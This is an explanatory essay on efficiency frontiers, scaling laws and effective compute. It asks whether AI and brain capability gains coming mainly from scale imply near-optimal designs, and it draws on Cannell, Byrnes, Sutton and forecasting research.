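# Must a System Be Near Its Efficiency Frontier for Capability Gains to Come Mainly from Scale?

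## What are an efficiency frontier and a gain from scale?

A learning system, whether an animal's brain or an artificial neural network, can become more capable in two ways. It can grow, using more neurons or more computation while its design stays the same, or its design can improve, so that it does more with the same resources. Some AI forecasters argue that evolution and intensive research both push designs close to the best achievable, so most further gains must come from growth. Others think large improvements in design remain to be found. The disagreement depends on what "close to the best achievable" means, and people in the debate use the phrase in several senses.

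The human brain is a familiar example of growth. Its cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, has about 16 billion neurons (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*). That is roughly twice the number in other great apes, according to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, which also reports that the layering of the cortex and the proportions of its cell types have not changed. The extra neurons seem to form more modules of a kind that already existed. These counts are rough. The usual figure for the whole brain, 86 billion neurons, comes from four male brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, puts the defensible range at 61 to 99 billion.

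Language models are a cleaner case because researchers can deliberately hold the design fixed. *Meta Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a suite of 88 training runs by Held and the Marin Community that all follow one recipe. The largest run used about 33,000 times as much computation as the smallest. Any advantage the largest model has over the smallest is a gain from scale, which is an improvement that comes from adding resources to an unchanged design.

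An efficiency frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the set of achievable designs that cannot improve on one measure without losing on another. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an online essay about AI forecasting, uses the example of cars, where a heavier car is safer but burns more fuel. Suppose three cars cost the same. The first weighs 1,200 kg and travels 20 km on a litre of petrol, the second weighs 1,800 kg and travels 14 km, and the third also weighs 1,800 kg but travels only 10 km. If nobody can build a car that improves on either of the first two in one respect without losing in the other, both are on the frontier. The third is not, because its makers could improve its fuel economy by 40% without reducing its mass. Slack is the factor by which a system could become more efficient before it reaches its frontier, so the third car has a slack of 1.4 in fuel economy and the other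 two have none.

In practice, researchers can observe only the best designs tried so far, not the frontier itself. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), which evaluates methods for predicting the results of large training runs, uses an observed frontier, which is the lowest error that any tested model reaches at each computing budget. A design that nobody has thought of yet could reach a lower error with the same budget.

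### Three kinds of limit

The outermost limit on efficiency is physical. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, that allows about 3×10²⁰ erasures per joule. Forethought's rough note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes ten erasures per arithmetic operation, which gives a ceiling of 3×10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips manage about 10¹³, leaving room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement. A reversible computer could in principle exceed this ceiling because it avoids erasing information.

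A much nearer limit applies within a design class, a family of designs that share a basic architecture and learning method. For example, transformers, the networks behind current language models, form a class when trained by gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce the error). Hardware has classes too, and almost all processors belong to one based on a technology called CMOS. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up the least energy that such a chip must use in switching transistors, charging wires and leaking current. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7×10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023, which are a few million times short of the more distant limit. The uncertainty is wide (the range for transistor switching alone covers more than three orders of magnitude),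 and the estimate leaves out reversible circuits, which would require a substantial redesign.

The remaining limit is the best design that anyone could build with the available materials and knowledge. It lies between the other two, because the best design may come from any class that people know how to build but must obey physics. Most of the argument is about this frontier, which is the hardest of the three to calculate. It also moves as hardware changes. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* remarks that no programmer will get a modern game engine to run on an old Atari console. But each new generation of hardware gave game programmers a partly new frontier to work towards.

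The same essay grew out of a dispute that conflated two of these limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature allows. This could mean that the brain is far from its efficiency frontier, so that engineers might match it on about a millionth of its energy without large sacrifices in size or speed. It could also mean only that the brain is far less efficient than a hypothetical reversible computer, which could be true even of a brain at its frontier. The essay places brains near their frontier.

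### Scale, compute and scaling laws

Scale is the amount of resources a design uses. In an animal, these are neurons and learning time. In a neural network, they are compute, data and parameters (the numbers the network learns). Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule estimates a language model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, it learns from. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP. The largest known training run listed by the research group Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Frontier developers have increased their training compute about fivefold a year since 2020.

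A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives a model's error as a function of its compute, data or size. Its simplest form for compute is

L = A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, C is compute, and A is a constant that depends on the design and the data. The scaling exponent α determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line with slope −α. Zhao and Ren (2026) note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−α). They also note that halving the loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, so a small difference in α can greatly change the compute needed.

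| Exponent α | Loss remaining after 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% | about 1,000,000 times |
| 0.10 | 79% | about 1,000 times |
| 1/6 | 68% | 64 times |

Research on language models supports all three values. The lowest is typical of the studies that *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 in their own small Transformers. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, derived 1/6 from theory and found that it fits two published families of models.

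Part of this spread comes from how researchers fit the curve. No model can predict text perfectly, because a writer could have continued a sentence in many ways. A fuller scaling law therefore adds a constant floor, the irreducible loss, and the simple formula describes only the loss above it. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, the same data give an exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor changes the exponent for loss against model size by nearly a factor of two. Exponents from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same fitting method.

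The same exponent also need not hold forever. Zhao and Ren stress that it describes a particular family of models over the range where it was fitted. In the Delphi runs, scaling was regular enough to predict, but a standard scaling law was not the best way to predict it. From the 81 smaller runs, the best method in *Meta Models* predicted the loss of the seven largest with an average error of 0.009 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), although the largest used 333 times more compute than any of the 81. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small runs had an average error of 0.149 nats.

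### Measuring a better design in units of compute

A better design can lower the constant A, which shifts the whole line down, and some designs may also change its slope. To compare such improvements with growth in scale, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure. Researchers train a model with compute C, add the improvement and record the performance. They then estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would perform equally well, and the gain is C′/C.

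Suppose the gain is 3, α is 0.1, and the old method reaches a loss of 1.00 (above the floor) with 10²¹ FLOP. The new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, about 3.3×10²⁰ FLOP. If its developers use the full 10²¹ FLOP instead, the loss falls to 3^(−0.1), or about 0.90, which the old method would have needed 3×10²¹ FLOP to reach. So a threefold gain lowers the loss by only about a tenth at the same compute. At fivefold growth a year, frontier developers triple their compute in about eight months anyway.

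Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the method that uses it. In the example, 10²¹ FLOP spent on the new method count as 3×10²¹ effective FLOP, measured against the old method. In computer vision, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a leading image classifier of 2012. Some of the reduction came from making fewer passes through the training data, and some from passes that each used less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They also defined effective parameters and effective data, to describe models that perform as though they were larger or had been trained on more text.

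One limitation of a single multiplier is that its size may depend on the amount of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical method that is worth a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP. An improvement is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with compute. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of C.

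The estimated gain also depends on the test. InstructGPT was an early method for training a language model to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues estimate its gain at more than 3,900 on instruction following but find no gain on many other language benchmarks. Erdil and colleagues, who use effective compute in their economic model *GATE* (2025), note that the measure does not distinguish between achieving an existing capability with less compute and reaching a new one. They keep it as a useful simplification, which seems fair as long as the yardstick and the test are stated.

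### Efficient with which resource?

Efficiency is always relative to some resource, such as energy, operations, data, money or time, even when people don't name it. A system can be near the frontier for one resource and far from it for another.

The gap between operation count and energy use is widest in computer hardware. Adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. A program with the fewest possible operations can therefore still waste energy by moving more data than it needs to. FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing one part of a Transformer, reduces this data movement. Gundlach and colleagues note that it saves time and energy without changing the operation count, so their own measure, training FLOP, does not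 capture the improvement.

The compute used to train a model is also separate from the compute used to run it. Asking a model to reason step by step requires no further training, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that on many benchmarks it improves performance more than a ninefold increase in training compute would. But each answer then takes about ten times as much compute, so whether the technique is efficient depends on how many answers the user wants.

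Energy also trades against time, even at the physical limit. In *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing*, Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2023) point out that a computer can reach Landauer's bound only by working infinitely slowly. They show that when a computation has to finish in a finite time, a serial machine's energy per operation grows without limit as the problem gets larger, while a parallel machine's can stay close to the bound.

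Estimates of how close a brain is to its energy-efficiency limit can vary by many orders of magnitude depending on what is counted. The human brain runs on about 10 to 20 watts, and *Information Thermodynamics* reports that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, so an animal with more neurons needs more food. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* compares the roughly 3 watts that the brain spends on computing and communication with a theoretical minimum of 2.37 watts, and concludes that it operates at 79% of its Landauer limit. The minimum comes from the paper's own model of how much information the brain handles, and the paper calls it a rough reference. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a measurement that blowflies spend 5×10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information, which is more than ten million times Landauer's bound. These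 figures describe different animals and count information differently, so they do not settle how efficient a brain is as a whole. They also do not measure data efficiency, which is how much experience a brain needs to learn something.

Forecasters care about slack because it limits how much AI could improve through better ideas alone. Forethought estimates, very roughly, that better software could raise effective compute by a factor of a trillion. If much of that gain could be achieved quickly, AI systems that do AI research might improve very fast on existing chips, and a small group with the right idea could overtake richer rivals. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls very rapid improvement after the full automation of AI research "quite plausible". If little slack remains, or if new methods help only in very large training runs, progress would depend more on the supply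 of chips and electricity, and the developers with the most compute would be hard to overtake. This also matters to governments because a legal cap on the size of training runs would restrain AI for longer if developers could not compensate with better methods.

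## Why might a long-optimised system end up near its frontier?

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neural networks and computer graphics, makes the fullest case that little slack remains. His two online essays from April 2023, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* and *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, answer Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI system slightly more capable than people improves its own software and becomes vastly more intelligent within days or hours. Chip factories could not expand that fast, so nearly all the improvement would have to come from more efficient software. Cannell thinks that software so much better than today's probably does not exist, and that if it does, it will be very hard to find.

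### A long search with a repeated answer

Engineers in a young field start far from the frontier and take the easy improvements first. Once those run out, most changes involve trade-offs. Cannell's standard example is Moore's law, the decades-long trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors. The trend began many orders of magnitude from the frontier, and chipmakers are now approaching the limits of miniaturisation.

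He applies the same reasoning to brains. Animals have had neural networks for about half a billion years, and natural selection has acted on a vast number of circuits. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons in total. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶.

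In Cannell's account, evolution repeatedly arrived at similar solutions in long-separated lineages. Human researchers then redid much of the search faster and also arrived at neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference (the rule for updating beliefs in the light of evidence). A dramatically better design would therefore have to lie in a rare and isolated region that both searches missed. It would also have to be as general as a neural network and run far more efficiently on chips that manufacturers increasingly tailor to neural networks. Cannell counts every year of smooth progress as further evidence against such a design.

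The link to scale comes from Cannell's view that the brain mostly runs one general learning method. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces this idea to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple, uniform structure. An older, rival theory holds that the mind is a patchwork of specialised mechanisms, which would leave plenty of room for a tidier design. If the general method is simple and people already know it, what a system can do depends mainly on how much compute goes into its training, as long as the architecture is flexible enough and the training converges. Cannell describes intelligence as proportional to training compute. That can't be literally true of language models, whose loss falls far more slowly than their compute grows, but the important part of the claim is that compute predicts the result better than the details of the design.

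Cannell argues only against a sudden gain of many orders of magnitude (OOM). In a footnote he reports finding room for "perhaps a few OOM improvement here or there", and he expects developers to need much of it just to reach powerful AI. Three orders of magnitude would still equal a little over four years of growth in training compute at the recent rate of fivefold a year. A system can therefore be near its frontier in Cannell's sense and still have enough room for improvement to matter to a forecaster.

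He also doubts that current language models are on the final scaling curve. He estimates that a person thinks the equivalent of about 10 tokens a second, or roughly 10 billion tokens in 30 years, while GPT-4 may have learned from a thousand times as many. A developer could spend the same compute on a brain-sized model that learns from one lifetime of experience, or on a model a hundred times smaller that learns from far more data. The two would have different strengths. GPT-4 knew more facts than any person but seemed to lack an expert's ability to reason about new problems. Both kinds of model could be on the frontier, so a developer who reaches it still has to choose between them.

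### New hardware reopens the frontier

Cannell's best example of a field that reaches its frontier quickly is video games. Every few years, a new generation of hardware arrived with several times the speed, memory and bandwidth of the last. Programmers often gained more by switching to methods that the old machines could not run than by running their old methods faster. Each generation therefore made new software improvements possible, and programmers such as John Carmack, who wrote the graphics code for *Doom* and *Quake*, soon reached the new frontier. Cannell thinks that better software could now get little more out of the old machines.

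Suppose a games console can perform 10 million operations for each frame, and programmers know two ways to draw shadows. The crude method takes 5 million operations and the realistic one takes 40 million. The crude method is the best available on this console because the realistic one takes too many operations. The next console can perform 80 million operations per frame, so programmers switch. The realistic method improves the picture, but nobody could have used it on the older console, so the improvement comes partly from design and partly from scale.

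Programmers can therefore stay close to a moving frontier for thirty years and still keep finding better methods. Cannell's account implies that if hardware stopped improving, they would soon stop finding them.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes something similar in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Much of the work on language models is fitting the training process to particular chips. On fixed hardware, the gains from this work are limited, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time and a number cannot take up less than one bit. Byrnes guesses that engineers might make a careless early implementation 20 times faster, and that after many months of work it could still be made perhaps 3 times faster. But developers keep buying faster chips and connecting more of them, which creates new inefficiencies to remove.

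Figures that a reader posted under the essay bear this out. In 2019 Nvidia's Megatron-LM software reached 30% of the peak speed of a single chip. In 2025 Meta reached the equivalent of 39% with Llama 4, but across 32,000 chips. Engineers needed a lot of invention to keep the chips about equally busy while the clusters grew enormously, so the percentages alone understate what they achieved in those six years.

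Scale can also determine when researchers notice a mistake. Until 2022, developers made their language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Byrnes suggests that nobody corrected this earlier partly because the mistake cost little until training runs became huge, and partly because the experiments needed to expose it were expensive.

### The record of failed alternatives

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar view in 2023, but he relied more on the history of deep learning than on biology. Researchers had already tried many approaches that sound as if they could bring a large jump in capability. They had trained networks to optimise other networks, let networks edit their own weights, used simulated evolution to search for architectures, and searched automatically for better training algorithms. Pope says most of these did not work very well,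 and that deep learning has improved more through larger models and more data. He also points out that the Transformer was designed for language, yet almost the same architecture can learn to recognise images, process audio and play games. To him this suggests that few learning methods are both simple and powerful, and that researchers have found one of them.

This evidence is more direct than anything from biology because it concerns the systems that people actually build, but it covers a short period. Pope's list included having language models rewrite their own training data, and Byrnes mentions that the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, later used a similar method. Muon, another later improvement, is a training algorithm that one of Byrnes's readers credits with roughly halving the compute needed. So researchers have continued to find useful methods since Pope wrote. A factor of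 two is far smaller than the many orders of magnitude that Pope and Cannell consider unlikely, but several such factors multiply.

### Two schools of thought about machine learning

Byrnes treats the question as part of a debate older than language models. One side holds that when people try to do something in machine learning, they very quickly get close to the highest efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other side holds that many improvements always remain, that finding them takes many thousands of person-years, and that together they would raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

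Byrnes associates the first school only "vaguely" with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, so his description of it shouldn't be read as Christiano's position. He does quote a claim Christiano made in 2018. Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given a large budget and all the technology of 2017 except the AI, could come close to the state of the art in supervised learning and reinforcement learning within three years. That is 60 person-years, while the second school expects many thousands. Nobody can run the experiment, but if Christiano is right, AI progress between 1990 and 2017 depended mostly on better computers and data.

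Byrnes himself leans towards the first school, but he applies the ceiling only to doing the same thing more efficiently, not to a paradigm shift, in which people start doing something different. His ceiling is the limit within a design class, while Cannell's is the best design of any class. The two can agree that researchers soon exhaust a given approach and still make opposite forecasts. Cannell infers that a sudden jump is unlikely. Byrnes expects an undiscovered paradigm to replace language models, and he thinks researchers would reach its ceiling quickly too, which would make the jump more sudden.

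He thinks the history of language models modestly supports the first school. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, have reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of 10. He acknowledges that this is uncertain and doesn't regard one case as strong evidence either way. The estimate also relies on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and a reader objected that these tested only a handful of the more than 40 changes the field had produced. One of the researchers replied that they were trying to explain progress up to 2023 and had deliberately left out later inventions.

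### Does convergence show that a solution is the best one?

Cannell's argument depends heavily on separate lineages having arrived at similar solutions. *Cephalopod Brains*, a review of octopuses and their relatives, reports that centralised nervous systems have evolved more than five times. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher intelligence*, elephants, whales and some birds independently developed mental and social abilities much like those of apes.

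Evidence from these animals also avoids a bias that affects evidence from human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that any species able to ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve will find that its own ancestors managed it, even if that happens on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The existence of clever octopuses and crows is not guaranteed in the same way. In a set of slides, Shulman concludes that their level of intelligence must be fairly easy to reach from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. He cautions that their nervous systems share an ancient origin. If so, the lineages all inherited the neuron and did not evolve intelligence independently from the start. Biologists still dispute the shared origin, and *Cephalopod Brains* cites evidence that nervous systems arose more than once.

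But what is easy to reach is not necessarily what is best. *The Arrival of the Frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) shows how large the difference can be, using models of RNA, a chain molecule that folds into a shape determined by its sequence. Vastly more sequences fold into some shapes than into others, so a random mutation is much more likely to produce a common shape than a rare one. In the models, the time a population takes to find a shape is roughly inversely proportional to the shape's frequency, so a shape that is a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times longer to find.

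They then simulated populations that could move to either of two fitter shapes, one common and one rare. The common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was far fitter. Natural selection can only favour variants that appear, and the rare shape often did not appear in time.

The same bias seems to operate in nature. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* (2021) reports that sampling RNA sequences at random, without selection, predicts very well how often different structures occur in living things. For chains only 20 units long, the most common shape has about 10¹⁰ times as many sequences as the rarest. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins bred on a computer to illustrate evolution.

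If neural circuits resemble RNA in this respect, evolution would keep arriving at the same kind of brain because mutations produce that kind most often, whether or not a better one exists. These results show that convergence is compatible with a large hidden inefficiency, but they give no reason to think brains have one, because nobody has measured how often mutations produce each kind of neural circuit.

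It is also unclear how similar the solutions are. *The Cosmic Zoo* notes that octopuses and vertebrates can both learn to make tools, although the anatomy of their central nervous systems is completely different. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for about 340 million years and also organise their brains differently. Cannell could reply that the underlying learning algorithm is the same, which may be true, but neuroscientists do not understand the algorithm well enough to check. If many different designs reach about the same level of ability, they may all have reached a common limit, or further intelligence may have stopped giving all of these animals a net advantage at about the same point.

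The agreement between brains and artificial networks is even weaker evidence, because engineers knew about brains. In *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, Solé and Seoane (2022) attribute the similarities partly to shared constraints and partly to imitation. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based the first artificial neuron on what biologists knew about real ones, and early image-recognition networks borrowed their layered structure from the visual system.

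Some of the resemblance seems to have arisen independently. When researchers train a network to recognise objects, some of its units come to respond much like neurons in the human visual system, although nobody designed them to. Solé and Seoane suggest this happens because edges are the simplest and most informative features of natural images, so any good vision system should learn to detect them. That supports Cannell's idea of a universal solution for the early stages of vision, but it is much weaker evidence about reasoning or planning.

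### How much does a failed search prove?

The rest of the argument says that if a far better design existed, someone or something would have found it by now. How much weight this deserves depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a much better design exists, and let s be the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a failed search, the probability that the design exists is

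p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose p, the probability before the search that the design exists, is 50%. A failed search lowers that probability to about 9% if the search had a 90% chance of finding an existing design, but only to about 47% if it had a 10% chance. Cannell's low estimate therefore requires a search that was wide as well as long.

Evolution could not test algorithms that need a billion sequential steps per second, because the brain's natural clock rate is, by Cannell's estimate, about 100 cycles per second. A computer chip can run such algorithms, and Yudkowsky considers it obvious that some tasks are much more efficient to perform this way. Cannell answers that physical constraints favour parallel computation in chips too. In one clock cycle, a large chip can execute one instruction of a serial program or perform tens of thousands of low-precision arithmetic operations. A reader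 who found Cannell mostly right still thought that evolution could easily have overlooked useful serial algorithms, but was about 80% confident that they would not bring the enormous advantage Yudkowsky expects. That seems reasonable, though it leaves about a 20% chance that they would.

Thousands of researchers have tried a great variety of ideas, as Pope's list shows, but the search has still been narrow in some ways. Another of Cannell's readers observed that Transformers attract almost all the attention and money because they are currently ahead. Cannell says a rival is unlikely to beat the current approach partly because chipmakers design for it, and he may be right for the next few years. But few people would find out whether a rival that lost on chips built for Transformers could have won on chips built for it, so rivals' failures are weaker evidence that Transformers are near the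 frontier.

### Selection for fitness

Even a thorough search finds only what it selects for, and natural selection does not select for intelligence as such. A cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to mature, and in a very dangerous environment it may not live long enough to benefit from what it learns. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of evolution's search went into problems unrelated to thinking, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and that it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. They consider it plausible that an engineer who avoided such waste could reduce the computation needed to repeat evolution by many orders of magnitude, but they found no basis for saying whether by 5, 10 or 25. The size of evolution's search is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly it explored designs for intelligence.

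In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) offer a way to decide when people can expect to do better than evolution. For any proposed human enhancement, they ask why humans have not already evolved to have it. A good answer may be that conditions have changed, that people want something other than reproductive success, or that evolution lacked a tool that engineers have. Head size at birth is an example of changed conditions, because caesarean sections have partly removed the limit that the birth canal set for most of human history.

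All three answers apply to AI. A data centre can draw far more power than any animal could get from food, its owners want it to do useful work rather than reproduce, and its builders can use materials that no cell can make. As in the video-game example, changing the hardware moves the frontier. A brain could be almost perfect for something that has to grow from cells and find its own food, and engineers working with silicon might still have a lot of room for improvement.

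One objection in the comments under *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* is that half a billion years of selection also shaped the brains of other apes, yet humans far surpassed them. So either ape brains were not near their frontier, or a successor can far surpass even a system near its frontier. Cannell replies that the human advantage came mainly from language and culture, which let knowledge accumulate across generations, and that this transition can happen only once. He regards the human brain as an ordinary primate brain that is larger and spends longer learning.

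## Does scale dominate only when a system is near its frontier?

A system can be far from its frontier and still improve mainly by growing, because the balance between growth and better design depends on how fast each is happening, not on how much room for better design remains. Cannell argues that brains and neural networks are close to the best achievable designs, so large further gains have to come from compute. The reverse doesn't follow. A history of gains from scale doesn't prove that the design was already close to the best, as some simple arithmetic shows.

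### Adding up growth

Let E be effective compute, C compute, and Q the efficiency of the method. Then E = C × Q, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln E = ln C + ln Q

If compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor q, scale's share of the growth is

ln c / (ln c + ln q)

The remaining slack does not appear in this expression.

The logarithms are there because compute and efficiency multiply. Suppose compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency 1.5-fold, so effective compute rises from 1 to 6. Compute alone would have added 3 and efficiency alone 0.5. The other 1.5 comes from the two together, with no obvious way to divide it between them. Logarithms divide the whole increase with nothing left over. They also suit scaling laws, in which each doubling of effective compute reduces the error (above the floor) by the same proportion.

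Forecasters already use this calculation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) multiplies a 1.5-fold yearly improvement in compute per dollar by 2.5-fold growth in spending and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency to get 11.25, which it rounds down to 10. The two compute factors account for about 55% of that growth on a log scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives fivefold growth in training compute and two- to sixfold growth in efficiency, which puts scale's share between 47% and 70%. Neither calculation requires knowing where the frontier is.

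The efficiency term is often the part of the gain that compute doesn't account for. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which measured how much faster people complete professional tasks with newer models, attributes 56% of the time saved to compute and 44% to algorithmic progress. That 44% includes the effect of users learning to work with AI as well as better design.

### Two illustrations

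The numbers in both of these cases are invented.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Slack at the start | 1,000 | 10 |
| Yearly growth factor of compute | 4 | 1.5 |
| Yearly growth factor of efficiency | 1.5 | 3 |
| Yearly growth factor of effective compute | 6 | 4.5 |
| Scale's share of the growth | 77% | 27% |
| Time until the slack runs out | about 17 years | about 2 years |

The last row is the logarithm of the slack divided by the logarithm of the yearly efficiency factor. For case A that is ln 1,000 / ln 1.5, or 17.0 years. Scale leads in case A even though it has a hundred times as much slack as case B.

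After about two years, case B reaches its frontier and its efficiency stops rising. Scale's share jumps from 27% to 100%, although compute is growing no faster than before. Effective compute now grows only 1.5-fold a year, down from 4.5-fold. A rise in scale's share therefore doesn't by itself show that scaling has become more powerful, because the share also rises when efficiency gains stop.

Slack does matter over long periods, because efficiency can never contribute more than the slack allows. If compute grows by a total factor K and the slack at the start is S, scale's share is at least ln K / (ln K + ln S), which is at least half once K reaches S. Over ten years, compute in case B grows by a factor of 58 and efficiency by a factor of only 10, so scale's share is 64%. A small slack therefore guarantees that scale will eventually lead if compute keeps growing, but a large slack doesn't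 determine which of the two will lead.

All this assumes a fixed frontier. Suppose that in case A new hardware also raises the best achievable efficiency 1.5-fold every year. Efficiency then improves every year while the slack stays at 1,000. In case B, the same change in the frontier would extend the two years to a little over three. After that, efficiency could still grow 1.5-fold a year by keeping up with the frontier, so a system with no slack would get only half of its growth from scale. Cannell's video-game programmers were in much the same position, although their improvements depended on someone supplying the new hardware.

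### Why slack can last

A design can stay inefficient for a long time because better ones are hard to find. Some methods help only in large training runs, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that others make small models worse but large ones better. A laboratory that screens ideas on small models would reject such a method. Forethought notes that when a method's advantage grows with compute, larger experiments make it easier to see that it beats a well-tuned older one. Until someone can afford those experiments, the inefficiency remains, and developers get most of their gains by scaling up existing designs.

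A design may also be stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes it worse even though a very different design would be much better. A search that proceeds by small improvements stops there. This can happen to natural selection, and to engineers who keep a change only if it raises the next test score. The system can still grow, because growth doesn't require leaving the local optimum. From outside, such a system looks just like one at its frontier, because small design changes achieve little and extra resources achieve a lot.

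Even when people know how to find an efficiency improvement, finding it may cost more than buying extra compute. Suppose a research project costs $20 million and would make training 1.5 times as efficient. A developer planning a single $10 million training run could get the same effect by spending another $5 million on compute. For a $1 billion run, the extra compute would cost $500 million, so the research would be much cheaper. The small developer could also wait, since a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year at the historical rate that Genewein and colleagues use. So one would expect fields with small budgets to leave more improvements unexploited, and the pressure to pursue them to grow as spending rises.

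### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A system therefore does not need to be near its frontier for capability gains to come mainly from scale. When a system is at the frontier of its design class, though, developers can improve it only by adding resources, switching to a new design class, or accepting a loss somewhere else, such as slower answers in return for better ones.

A system at its efficiency frontier needs more resources or a new design class to improve, but this does not imply that it will improve. The resources may not become available, or they may cost more than the improvement is worth. With a fixed amount of compute and no new design class, the system would stop improving. Anyone who forecasts continued progress for a near-optimal system therefore also needs to forecast compute.

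The history of language models shows that a system isn't necessarily near its efficiency frontier just because its gains come mainly from scale. Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute contributed more than better algorithms to progress between 2012 and 2023. Over the same years, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Part of that saving may have depended on the growth in compute, but designs that left so much room for improvement were not close to optimal.

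Gains that came mainly from scale are weak evidence that a system is near its efficiency frontier. Suppose that every system near its frontier improves mainly through scale, and that half of the systems far from it do too. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a system was near its frontier should raise that to 67% on learning that its gains came mainly from scale. A long, well-funded search that found few efficiency improvements would be better evidence. The rate of efficiency growth alone is not enough to show whether a system is near its frontier, because a rate of 1.5-fold a year could mean that little room for improvement is left or that few people are looking for improvements.

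### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known case for scale in AI does not assume that designs are near-optimal. Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research, argues that general methods which use a great deal of computation perform best in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as though the amount available to them were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. This helps for a while, but over slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes the carefully built one.

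Chess is Sutton's first example. Most researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by self-play. In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Programs that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did much more computation.

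The hand-built programs resemble designs stuck at a local optimum. Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but its gains then level off and it can hold back progress, because it complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. A researcher who judged each change by its immediate effect would have kept adding knowledge.

The winners were not at their frontier either. The statistical speech recognisers that won in the 1970s later gave way to deep learning, which uses even less human knowledge and more computation. If they had been close to the best achievable design, deep learning could not have improved on them much. Sutton's argument depends only on computation getting cheaper quickly and on some methods being able to keep using more of it.

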